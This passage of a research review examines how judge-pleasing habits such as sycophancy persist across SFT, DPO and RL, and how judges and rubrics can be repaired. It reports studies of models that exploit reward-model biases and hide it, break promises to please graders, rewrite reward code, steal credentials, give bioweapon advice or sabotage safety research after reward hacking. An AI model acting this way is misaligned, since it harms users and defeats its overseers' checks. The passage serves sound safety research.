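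The table shows results after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The last row is in percentage points and the others are in percent.

| Habit | Source | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | Blank and colleagues | 12.5 → 31.6 → 33.0 | 11.4 → 7.0 → 5.3 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | Yang and colleagues | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
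| Validates a poster judged to be in the wrong | Yang and colleagues | 74.0 → 87.6 → 82.4 | 55.6 → 51.1 → 52.6 |
| Avoids giving that poster direct guidance | Yang and colleagues | 65.8 → 83.9 → 87.0 | 67.2 → 82.8 → 83.2 |
| Accepts that poster's view of the situation | Yang and colleagues | 87.7 → 70.5 → 74.3 | 92.5 → 91.0 → 91.6 |
| Extra agreement once the user has settled on a choice | Parikh | +13 → +18 → +18 | +20 → +24 → +24 |

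Reinforcement learning changed none of Tülu 3's results by more than two points, so the model mostly kept the habits it had after DPO. Tülu 3 had no judge at that stage. Olmo 3, which had a chat judge, changed more. Reinforcement learning removed about five of the 14 points that DPO had added to validation, but added three points to DPO's increase in indirect answers. Parikh also tested the 32B Olmo 3.1, where DPO raised the extra agreement with a settled choice from +19 to +42. It then fell to +36 after reinforcement learning, a drop well within the margin of error.

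The largest increase during reinforcement learning was in siding with the user's opinion, which rose by 11.7 points in Olmo 3. The judge, Qwen3 32B, may have rewarded agreement, as many judges do. But preference tuning had raised this habit by only 2.2 points, while the habit it raised most, dropping correct answers, hardly grew afterwards. Tülu 3 is a poor comparison because it was already at 92% before reinforcement learning and had little room to rise. Retraining Olmo 3 without the judged chat prompts would show whether the judge was responsible.

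SmolLM3 is the clearest case of a habit fading in Yang and colleagues' data, but it provides little evidence about judged training. Its rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 53.4% after SFT to 48.0% after preference tuning and 42.6% in the final model. The last drop came when the developers averaged the model's weights with those of another checkpoint, without any reinforcement learning.

Comparisons of released checkpoints can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other changes between stages. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) make this point about the literature in general in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calling the evidence that preference-based training strengthens sycophancy mostly observational.

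Experiments that change only the reward are more informative. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 GRPO runs, of which 20 emphasised a value, such as mentorship, and 20 suppressed one. After 1,000 steps, 19 of the runs that emphasised a value were more sycophantic than a neutral run, and all 20 that suppressed one were less sycophantic. The individual differences were small, and 38 of the 40 confidence intervals overlapped the neutral run's, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the reward.

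### Why a late stage may leave a habit alone

Earlier habits may often persist simply because the last stage changes the model very little. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) compared how far released training stages moved a model's weights. SFT moved them by about 15% of their norm (their overall size), and DPO by 0.1% or less. But DPO's changes were far more concentrated on what affects the output. Shiromani calls this leverage, defined as how many times more an update shifts the model's next-word probabilities than a random change of the same size would.

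For a small update, the shift in those probabilities is roughly proportional to leverage times the square of the distance moved. In the 1B version of OLMo 2, DPO moved the weights by 0.085% with a leverage of 1,452. Reinforcement learning then moved them by 0.053% with a leverage of 563. That works out at

$$\frac{1452 \times 0.085^2}{563 \times 0.053^2} \approx 6.6$$

so reinforcement learning shifted the model's predictions about a seventh as much as DPO did.

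This suggests that a habit from preference tuning will usually survive unless the later reward acts on it directly. The calculation is only rough, because the shift is an average over web, chat, maths and code text, which can hide a large change on particular prompts. The rewards in that stage also came from automatic checks, and a long run against an exploitable judge can change a model much more, as happened to the SFT policy in *OPD Before RL*.

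### Length and formatting

Writing long answers is the habit most likely to fade, because reinforcement learning often disadvantages them whatever the judge prefers. *DeReason* (2026) followed a policy that had become wordy in SFT and was then trained on reasoning questions with verifiable rewards. Its highest-reward answers shrank from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000. When training started from the base model instead, high-scoring answers began at about 1,200 tokens and stayed that long or grew. The direction of change therefore depended on the policy that earlier training had produced. But these rewards measured correctness, and a judge that scored long answers higher could have kept the first policy wordy.

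For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from DPO models trained with and without the filter on length differences. The model trained on filtered pairs improved more steadily on most benchmarks, while the other showed earlier signs of instability. The chat judge and the rest of the recipe were the same, so something from preference tuning affected the later stage. The comparison covered benchmark scores and stability, so it doesn't show whether the judge rewarded length again. Ettinger and colleagues also chose their final checkpoint partly for its answer length and how it felt to use, so the length of the released model's answers is not just a result of training.

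There is less evidence about habits of formatting and phrasing. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that an instruction-tuned 1B OLMo model overused headings more than any of the 12 other models tested, including its own base model. The paper didn't test the training stages between the base and instruction-tuned models, so the headings could have come from SFT, preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

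*Not X, but When* (2026) tested separate training stages for a Mandarin construction that commercial models overuse. Those models produced it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of 12 open base, SFT and DPO checkpoints produced it less than 0.5 times per 10,000. The open models seem to lack whatever training made the habit common in commercial ones, so they can't show at which stage it arose or whether it later grew.

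### One judge at two stages

*OPD Before RL* also includes an experiment that used the same judge, Qwen3-32B, at both stages, although the first stage was SFT. The teacher wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 health prompts, and Qwen3-32B scored them against the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned policies on the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt, the four lowest or four chosen at random, and ran each version three times. They then trained all the policies with the same reinforcement learning.

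The policies trained on the answers the judge ranked highest started with a small lead over those trained on the answers it ranked lowest. After 300 steps, the two groups had about the same average score, so the effect of the judge's early rankings had faded on this measure.

A habit could still have carried over without affecting the scores, which also came from Qwen3-32B. The policies may have picked up the same habits from reinforcement learning regardless of their starting point. The first stage was also a weak test, since one model wrote all eight answers and each policy trained on half of them. DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers would have pushed the policies much harder towards whatever the judge preferred.

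## Whether models learn the judge's tastes or learn about the judge

Suppose a woman asks for advice about a sister who wants money, and a policy trained against a judge adds a paragraph telling her that her feelings are valid. Three explanations would fit the same paragraph and the same score. The policy may have a fixed habit of adding that paragraph, whoever reads or grades the reply. It may be doing evaluator modelling, which means representing who or what grades an answer and what that grader will accept, and acting on it. Or it may be reward-seeking, which means choosing whatever it predicts will earn reward, even if the woman asked for two sentences and no comfort.

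Evaluator modelling doesn't have to lead to reward-seeking. A model could use what it knows about a grader only to choose between replies that help the user equally. Such a model would behave differently from a reward-seeking one when the grader's scores conflict with what the user wants.

| Explanation | A new judge dislikes the paragraph | The model learns who will grade the reply | The model expects no grading |
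|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | The paragraph stays until further training removes it | No change | No change |
| Evaluator modelling | The paragraph goes if the model knows about the new judge's preferences | The reply moves towards that grader's preferences, but not necessarily against the user's wishes | Features meant for the grader disappear |
| Reward-seeking | The paragraph goes if the model believes that the new judge controls the reward | The reply follows the grader even against the user's wishes | Reward gives no guidance, so the reply depends on what else the model has learned |

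Replacing the judge is a weak test unless the model can tell that the judge has changed. If it can't, all three policies will write the paragraph at first and then write it less often as training continues.

Telling the model who is grading is a stronger test, but a capable model may suspect a trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from tests in which a grader's preference conflicts with someone else's. One model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Another treated the grader's preference as a trap. Siding with the user can therefore be a form of reward-seeking.

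### Text addressed to the grader

Some policies trained against judges write text that seems aimed only at the grader. The policy in Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiment generated claims to have met a rubric that the user had never mentioned, and Liu and colleagues' policy generated praise for its own refusals. A language-model judge supplied the reward during reinforcement learning in both cases. The natural reading is that these policies had learned that something was grading them and what to write for it.

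Turner (2022) gives reasons to doubt this reading in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward makes whatever the network just did more likely in similar situations, and that a trained agent does not necessarily want it. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as those for recognising trash and grabbing it. It strengthens computations about reward only if those were already active too.

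Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. He is answering the usual reply that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Similarly, evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

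The same argument covers claims about rubrics. If some sampled answers happen to end by claiming to meet all the criteria, and the judge keeps scoring them above the rest of their groups, GRPO will make the claim more common, even if the policy has no concept of a judge. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, training spread a lone "{" in the same way, although a bracket makes no appeal to a reader. Liu and colleagues' policy also fooled GPT-4.1, but this doesn't support the case for evaluator modelling, since judges may share the same errors.

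Turner's argument has two limits here. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, and a model can represent its grader without preferring reward nearly that strongly. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about examiners, rubrics and reward, so it can reason about its grader from the first step of reinforcement learning, and reward can then strengthen that reasoning whenever it helps the model score well.

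He also concedes that training on a broad range of tasks may favour thinking about reward, because such thinking can help on all of them, while a skill specific to one task is reinforced only there. Rubric-based training seems to fit. Telling users their feelings are valid earns credit on some prompts, but guessing what the rubric contains could earn it on nearly all of them. Turner counters that training favours doing the rewarded tasks well just as strongly, and a good adviser will meet many criteria without thinking about a rubric.

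The argument therefore depends on how often a policy already reasons about its grader when reinforcement learning begins. Preference tuning could make this reasoning more common if judges tended to choose answers that came from it, but DPO could learn it only if the chosen answers showed some trace of it.

### A model taught what reward models like

The strongest demonstration that training can build something like evaluator modelling is a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes the model, which was made to test whether four teams of researchers could discover its hidden aim.

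Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising health advice that tells people to see a doctor. They then used SFT and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit most of these biases. The model also learned to exploit the few they left out of this training, which it had only read about.

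Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B with preference tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After training the model on the documents, they had it write six answers to each prompt. For four of these, they instructed the model to maximise a reward model's score and began its private plan with a sentence about exploiting biases. The AI feedback came from a language model that only counted how many of the listed biases each answer exploited. They then used the two highest-scoring answers as the chosen responses in DPO and the two lowest-scoring as the rejected ones.

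The researchers trained on 46 biases and removed examples involving five others. DPO raised exploitation of those five too, but SFT on only the high-scoring answers reduced it below the level that the documents had produced.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples where an answer could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. SFT would teach the model to imitate those answers, including not exploiting the bias. DPO learns only from the differences between the two answers in a pair, and in this case one answer exploited biases and the other didn't. If this is right, preference tuning can teach a model something more general than SFT does with the same chosen answers.

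A fixed habit of adding chocolate to recipes can't explain why a model starts exploiting a different bias. But the model had already seen documents describing what reward models favour, and the chosen answers mostly came from a model instructed to maximise a reward model's score. Training with an ordinary judge involves neither such documents nor such instructions, although pretraining data does include research on judges' preference for long answers.

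It is also unclear how much the replicated Llama model's behavior depended on the preferences belonging to a reward model. In another test, the researchers gave it news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. Some versions attributed the preference to a reward model and others to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that aims to do what reward models favor should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to a reward model. With training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, but only slightly in the Llama model, where the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The Llama model may mainly have learned to act out the quirks described in its training documents.

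Evidence from inside the model is also mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues used a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, and found one feature that was active when the model exploited quite different biases, such as adding needless decimal places and recommending films. The feature was also active on the documents about reward models, which suggests that the model had linked these behaviours internally. In the original Llama, however, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text.

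Asking a model about its aims cannot replace such tests. Before the last training stage, a user asked the replicated model why it had given a probability as both a percentage and odds, and it attributed this to reward-model bias. After that stage, it said that odds were a helpful way to express probabilities, and the rate at which it confessed to an automated interviewer fell to nearly zero.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

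Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, test for reward-seeking more directly, by changing what a model believes about its grader. They use synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, instead of stating the belief in the prompt. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

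Changing one belief isn't enough. A model that learns that graders prefer one style of Python code may assume that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers therefore train two copies of a model. In one, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$, such as the users, prefers its opposite. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the share of answers with the feature, the grader gap is

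$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A fixed habit gives a gap of zero, because both copies write the same way. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

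They then tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap tended to rise during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

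| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader against its own developers, which evaluator modelling alone wouldn't predict. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty. This makes the absolute rates harder to interpret, but it should affect the comparison between the two copies less.

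These documents described an automated code grader, not a judge of advice or creative writing. OpenAI hasn't said what mix of tests and judges graded the o3 run. The method would still suit a policy trained with a judge well. One copy could learn that the judge likes reassurance and users don't, and the other could learn the opposite. If both copies kept writing the paragraph telling users their feelings are valid, the habit wouldn't depend on what they believed about the judge.

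The method also works only if the documents change what the model believes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view in debates and approved more of its own hacks. Yet when it later learned to hack coding tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. In these experiments, documents could create a new association but did not easily override an existing one. Højmark and colleagues' invented coding preferences are mostly new associations, so this problem should affect tests of them less than it affects the honesty test. A belief too shallow to affect behaviour would also tend to shrink the gap between copies, so it is unlikely to explain the large gap at the late checkpoint.

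Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. But they measured a grader gap of 86 percentage points on one coding feature in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a similarly trained Kimi K2.5.

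### From mild gaming to serious misbehaviour

If training with a judge builds a general tendency to pursue reward, mild gaming should spread to more serious kinds. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this in which a Claude model was trained on increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with users' politics to altering a checklist. The reward came mostly from automated checks. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote that code without having been trained to, but in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

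*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used SFT on about a thousand harmless examples, so no grader supplied a reward. The requests explained how someone would evaluate the answer, and the answers exploited that method. When the trained models could choose their grader, they preferred less knowledgeable ones. A habit of using certain phrases wouldn't produce that preference, so this is good evidence that the models had learned to model the evaluator. But every example stated the grading method, which makes the link between grader and answer much easier to learn than in ordinary judged training. One of the models, GPT-4.1, also began to give harmful answers unrelated to grading.

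In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues) studied reinforcement learning in the company's real coding environments, where tests graded the model's work. The model had learned about possible hacks from synthetic documents. After it learned to use those hacks, it also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious actors. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, although the model still hacked.

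Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. The models that learned to hack were doing so nearly all the time by the end, and misalignment rose as hacking began. When the prompt called hacking acceptable, misalignment stayed close to that of models that never hacked. The UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which also used coding tasks, found consistent hacking in open models but less consistent misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking without severe misalignment.

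The reward and the hacks were the same with and without the prompt, so what spread must have depended partly on how the model interpreted its own behaviour. Skipping a test is obviously cheating, but a model that adds a reassuring paragraph may have no sign that it is cheating, because the paragraph looks like ordinary kindness. If so, pleasing a judge in this way should lead to less serious misbehaviour than cheating on tests does. Falsely claiming to have met a rubric is closer to cheating, but none of these experiments trained a model on such claims.

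In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing what happens when a model expects no grading. They trained Hacker-Opus, an Opus-sized Anthropic model, on 80 production environments with known loopholes, with rewards based on task results. In simulated security tests, it stole credentials and attacked outside companies to obtain an answer key, which the checkpoint it started from never did. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons.

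Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader or no way to earn reward by misbehaving. A fixed habit of attacking systems would be less sensitive to the grader, so Qi and colleagues describe the model as seeking reward within each episode. They found no sign that it tried to protect itself or gain reward beyond the current task. However, the evaluations in which it behaved well often lacked both a grader and a reward for misbehaving, so they don't show which absence explains the good behavior.

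### Reasoning about graders during training

Studies of models' reasoning show how often models think about graders, which is what matters in Turner's argument. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) measured what it calls metagaming, or reasoning about feedback and oversight from outside the scenario the model is in. A language model flagged metagaming in the written reasoning of o3 checkpoints from the same capabilities run.

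Metagaming increased during the run on both alignment and capability evaluations. In one scenario, it rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often, and it increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whatever might be checking its work.

The rate of successful reward hacking OpenAI observed in training stayed very low over this period. A model can therefore learn to think about its grader without learning to cheat it, and a developer who looks only for exploits could miss the change. Metagaming also differs from reward-seeking, because a model may reason about what a grader rewards and then ignore it.

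Training between the end of the capabilities run and deployment reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

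Anthropic has looked for unspoken thoughts about graders in models' internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned. This is stronger evidence of evaluator modelling than text addressed to a grader, because a fixed habit wouldn't depend on that representation.

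Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 adds that grader awareness varied between groups of coding environments and was lower in deployment settings than in training. Explicit metagaming was rare in ordinary use of OpenAI's models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns and about 0.01% of internal conversations with the company's coding agent, Codex.

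## Changing or repairing the judge between stages

A developer who knows that a judge has favoured reassuring paragraphs in preference tuning can use a different judge for reinforcement learning. This helps only if the new judge doesn't make the same mistakes.

### Do judges make different mistakes?

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) tested this with preference tuning on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and scored them itself, without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected, in a form of self-play. Zhou measured true accuracy with a "hidden anchor", an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge had access to.

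When Zhou trained a model on the judge's verdicts, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the pass rate stayed flat, so training on the verdicts caused the rise.

Zhou then had other judges grade the same policy's wrong answers. The last row of the table is calculated by multiplying the three judges' individual rates.

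| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| The same three, if their errors were independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

The training did not use Llama or Gemma, yet both accepted more wrong answers after it. A developer who switched from Qwen to Gemma at this point would start reinforcement learning with a judge that accepts 92% of the policy's wrong answers. Llama would be a better choice, mostly because it was already stricter before the training.

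Requiring all three judges to agree hardly helped. If their errors overlapped completely, the ensemble would accept as many wrong answers as its strictest member, Llama. The observed rate was 83% of the way from independence to complete overlap, both before and after self-play. Self-play made each judge wrong more often but, by this measure, didn't make their errors more alike. Even three independent judges with the resulting error rates would have accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The 55% comes from the run with the lowest rate, and the average over three runs was 65%.

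Using the ensemble as the reward was worse. On a smaller test of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. The ensemble also required three verdicts per answer instead of one, and accuracy didn't improve.

These results come from a setting that favours exploitation of the judge. Zhou made the policy answer in a short fixed format without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be larger when the policy is weak. When the policy could reason first, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 0.09. With Gemma as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs.

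A stronger judge may still be worth using. The strong judge that Mahmoud and colleagues used in reinforcement learning made the same kinds of errors as the weak one, but far fewer of them.

### Having the judge answer first

In Zhou's experiments, the prompt change that did work was requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was told to solve the problem itself while looking at the policy's answer, it still accepted 71.9%. Zhou also repeated the DPO training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the exploitation but did not improve the policy's accuracy at maths.

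Having the judge solve each problem independently can require little extra computation, because it can reuse one solution to grade every answer to that problem. In Zhou's experiments with the Gemma policy, an ordinary verdict could use up to 256 tokens and an independent solution up to 2,048. For a group of eight answers, both methods therefore have the same total limit of 2,048 tokens.

Having the judge commit to its own solution before grading works only if the judge can do the task. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this method on small programming tasks, using a search that repeatedly kept the highest-scoring programs but trained no model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. On a task about merging intervals, 90 and 93 of 96 programs in two runs scored highly but failed hidden tests. When Opus committed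 to its own solution first, both counts fell to zero. On a task about parsing durations, the same change raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because Opus's own solution was wrong and programs that shared its mistake scored well.

A developer can check for this beforehand by asking the judge to do the tasks. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Haiku was also much harder to fool with an ordinary judging prompt, as only 4 of the 96 programs in its interval run scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Neither model solved the duration task. The check cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku. Opus's two failed attempts at the interval task also suggest that its perfect result on intervals involved some luck.

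This seems hard to apply to the woman whose sister wants money. The judge could write its own reply first, but many good replies would look nothing like it. Rewarding similarity to its reply would make the judge's style the standard, which is the self-preference a developer would want to avoid. Training a judge to reject known bad answers, as Master-RM does for empty openings, doesn't require a single correct reply but covers only errors someone has already found.

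### Dropping criteria at random

A developer can also keep the judge and change the rubric. In ordinary rubric-based reinforcement learning, the same criteria apply at every step, so a criterion that the judge credits too easily is a fixed target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, proposed in August 2026 to leave out a random subset of the criteria at each step. The reward becomes

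$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is the judge's verdict, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. All answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

Suppose the rubric for the sister question has four criteria: wording the user can say aloud (weight 5), a clear refusal (4), some other form of help (3) and acknowledging the user's feelings (2). An answer that meets the first two scores 9/14, or 0.64. Adding a reassuring paragraph raises this to 11/14, or 0.79. If the step leaves out the criterion about feelings, the answer scores 9/12, or 0.75, with or without the paragraph.

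Over many steps, though, every criterion is dropped equally often, so the paragraph keeps its usual share of the expected reward and only the noise changes. Suppose one answer leads its group by six points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six criteria. With half of the criteria dropped at random, both leads average three points, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second about 1.2. Training may therefore learn broad improvements more reliably than tricks that satisfy one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

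Qwen3 policies were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge. The table shows the average reference score late in training, as a percentage, for runs with no dropout, about 30% dropout and about 50% dropout.

| Policy size | HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | ResearchQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
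| 1.7 billion | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

The largest gains from dropout are 3 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The HealthBench-Hard gain is doubtful because it comes from one run that scored 26.2, while another run with the same settings averaged 23.1, about the same as without dropout. Most other results come from single runs. The ResearchQA gain is more convincing because it appeared at all three sizes and both dropout rates.

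Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Judged against Claude's grades, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 29.5% of criteria with dropout, compared with 37.3% without it.

Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the same policy peaked at 67.5 around step 200, ten points above its late average with dropout. But a developer has to be able to tell when the peak has passed. The reference judge can show this, but it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. The self-internalization gap might be a cheaper signal because it needs no second judge.

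Dropout needs no extra verdicts, because the judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway. It is less effective when several criteria reward the same thing. At a rate of 50%, two criteria that both reward reassurance are dropped together in only about a quarter of steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raises this to half and requires grouping the criteria only once, before training. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 again depends on which of the repeated runs are compared, since in the other pair ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

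### Rewriting the rubric during training or before it

Unlike dropout, OnlineRubrics can add new criteria to the rubric during reinforcement learning (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, October 2025). At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to each prompt, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It turns the differences into about eight new criteria, which join the human-written rubric for that step. For example, if the current policy has begun to pad its advice, o3-mini could add a criterion against padding.

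Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The fixed human rubrics raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, and the better OnlineRubrics variant raised it to 55.0%. Most of this gain disappears after correction for length. The corrected win rate was 28.2% before training, 28.0% with the fixed rubrics and 30.4% with the same OnlineRubrics variant. The other variant, which compares the policy with its starting version instead of its most recent one, reached 31.5%. OnlineRubrics therefore improved the answers somewhat beyond making them longer, but far less than the raw win rates suggest.

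It is also the most expensive of the rubric methods. It makes eight comparisons per prompt on each pass through the data, so three passes over 1,500 prompts take 36,000 calls to o3-mini, plus the calls that remove duplicate criteria.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) repairs the rubric before training. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that satisfies every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia, so the repaired rubric checks the location too. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without a change.

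A judge using the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. GRPO with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies, though some margins were small. For Qwen3-4B, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 42.4%, against 42.2% for the next best method. GPT-4.1 graded these benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training reward, so the two models may share errors.

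The work RubricArmor requires doesn't grow with the length of training, and a developer could use the repaired rubrics both to label preference pairs and to score answers later. But any flaw the attacks missed would affect both stages. RubricArmor also relies on an attacking model to predict what a policy will do, so it may repair weaknesses the policy would never have exploited and miss a habit that preference tuning has made common. OnlineRubrics works from the policy's actual answers, but it can respond only after a habit has appeared. The evidence that either method reduces reward hacking is indirect, since it consists of better final scores.

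New rubrics can also introduce new errors. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence contained no prevention trials, but a rubric by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%. An attacking model that gave this answer scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36. Depending on which model wrote the rubrics, dishonest answers scored at least as well as honest ones on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks.

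The choice of checking model also greatly affected the measured exploitation rate. On 45 harder tasks, Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the setup of the model that decided which answers were dishonest. The three setups gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. RubricArmor uses a similar check to confirm that its bad answers are bad, so a mistake in that check can end up in the repaired rubric.

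### Auditing the policy before reinforcement learning

A developer can check what the preference-tuned policy is likely to exploit and then change the policy instead of the judge. One way to check is with Lyu and colleagues' exposure score, which multiplies how often a policy writes a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

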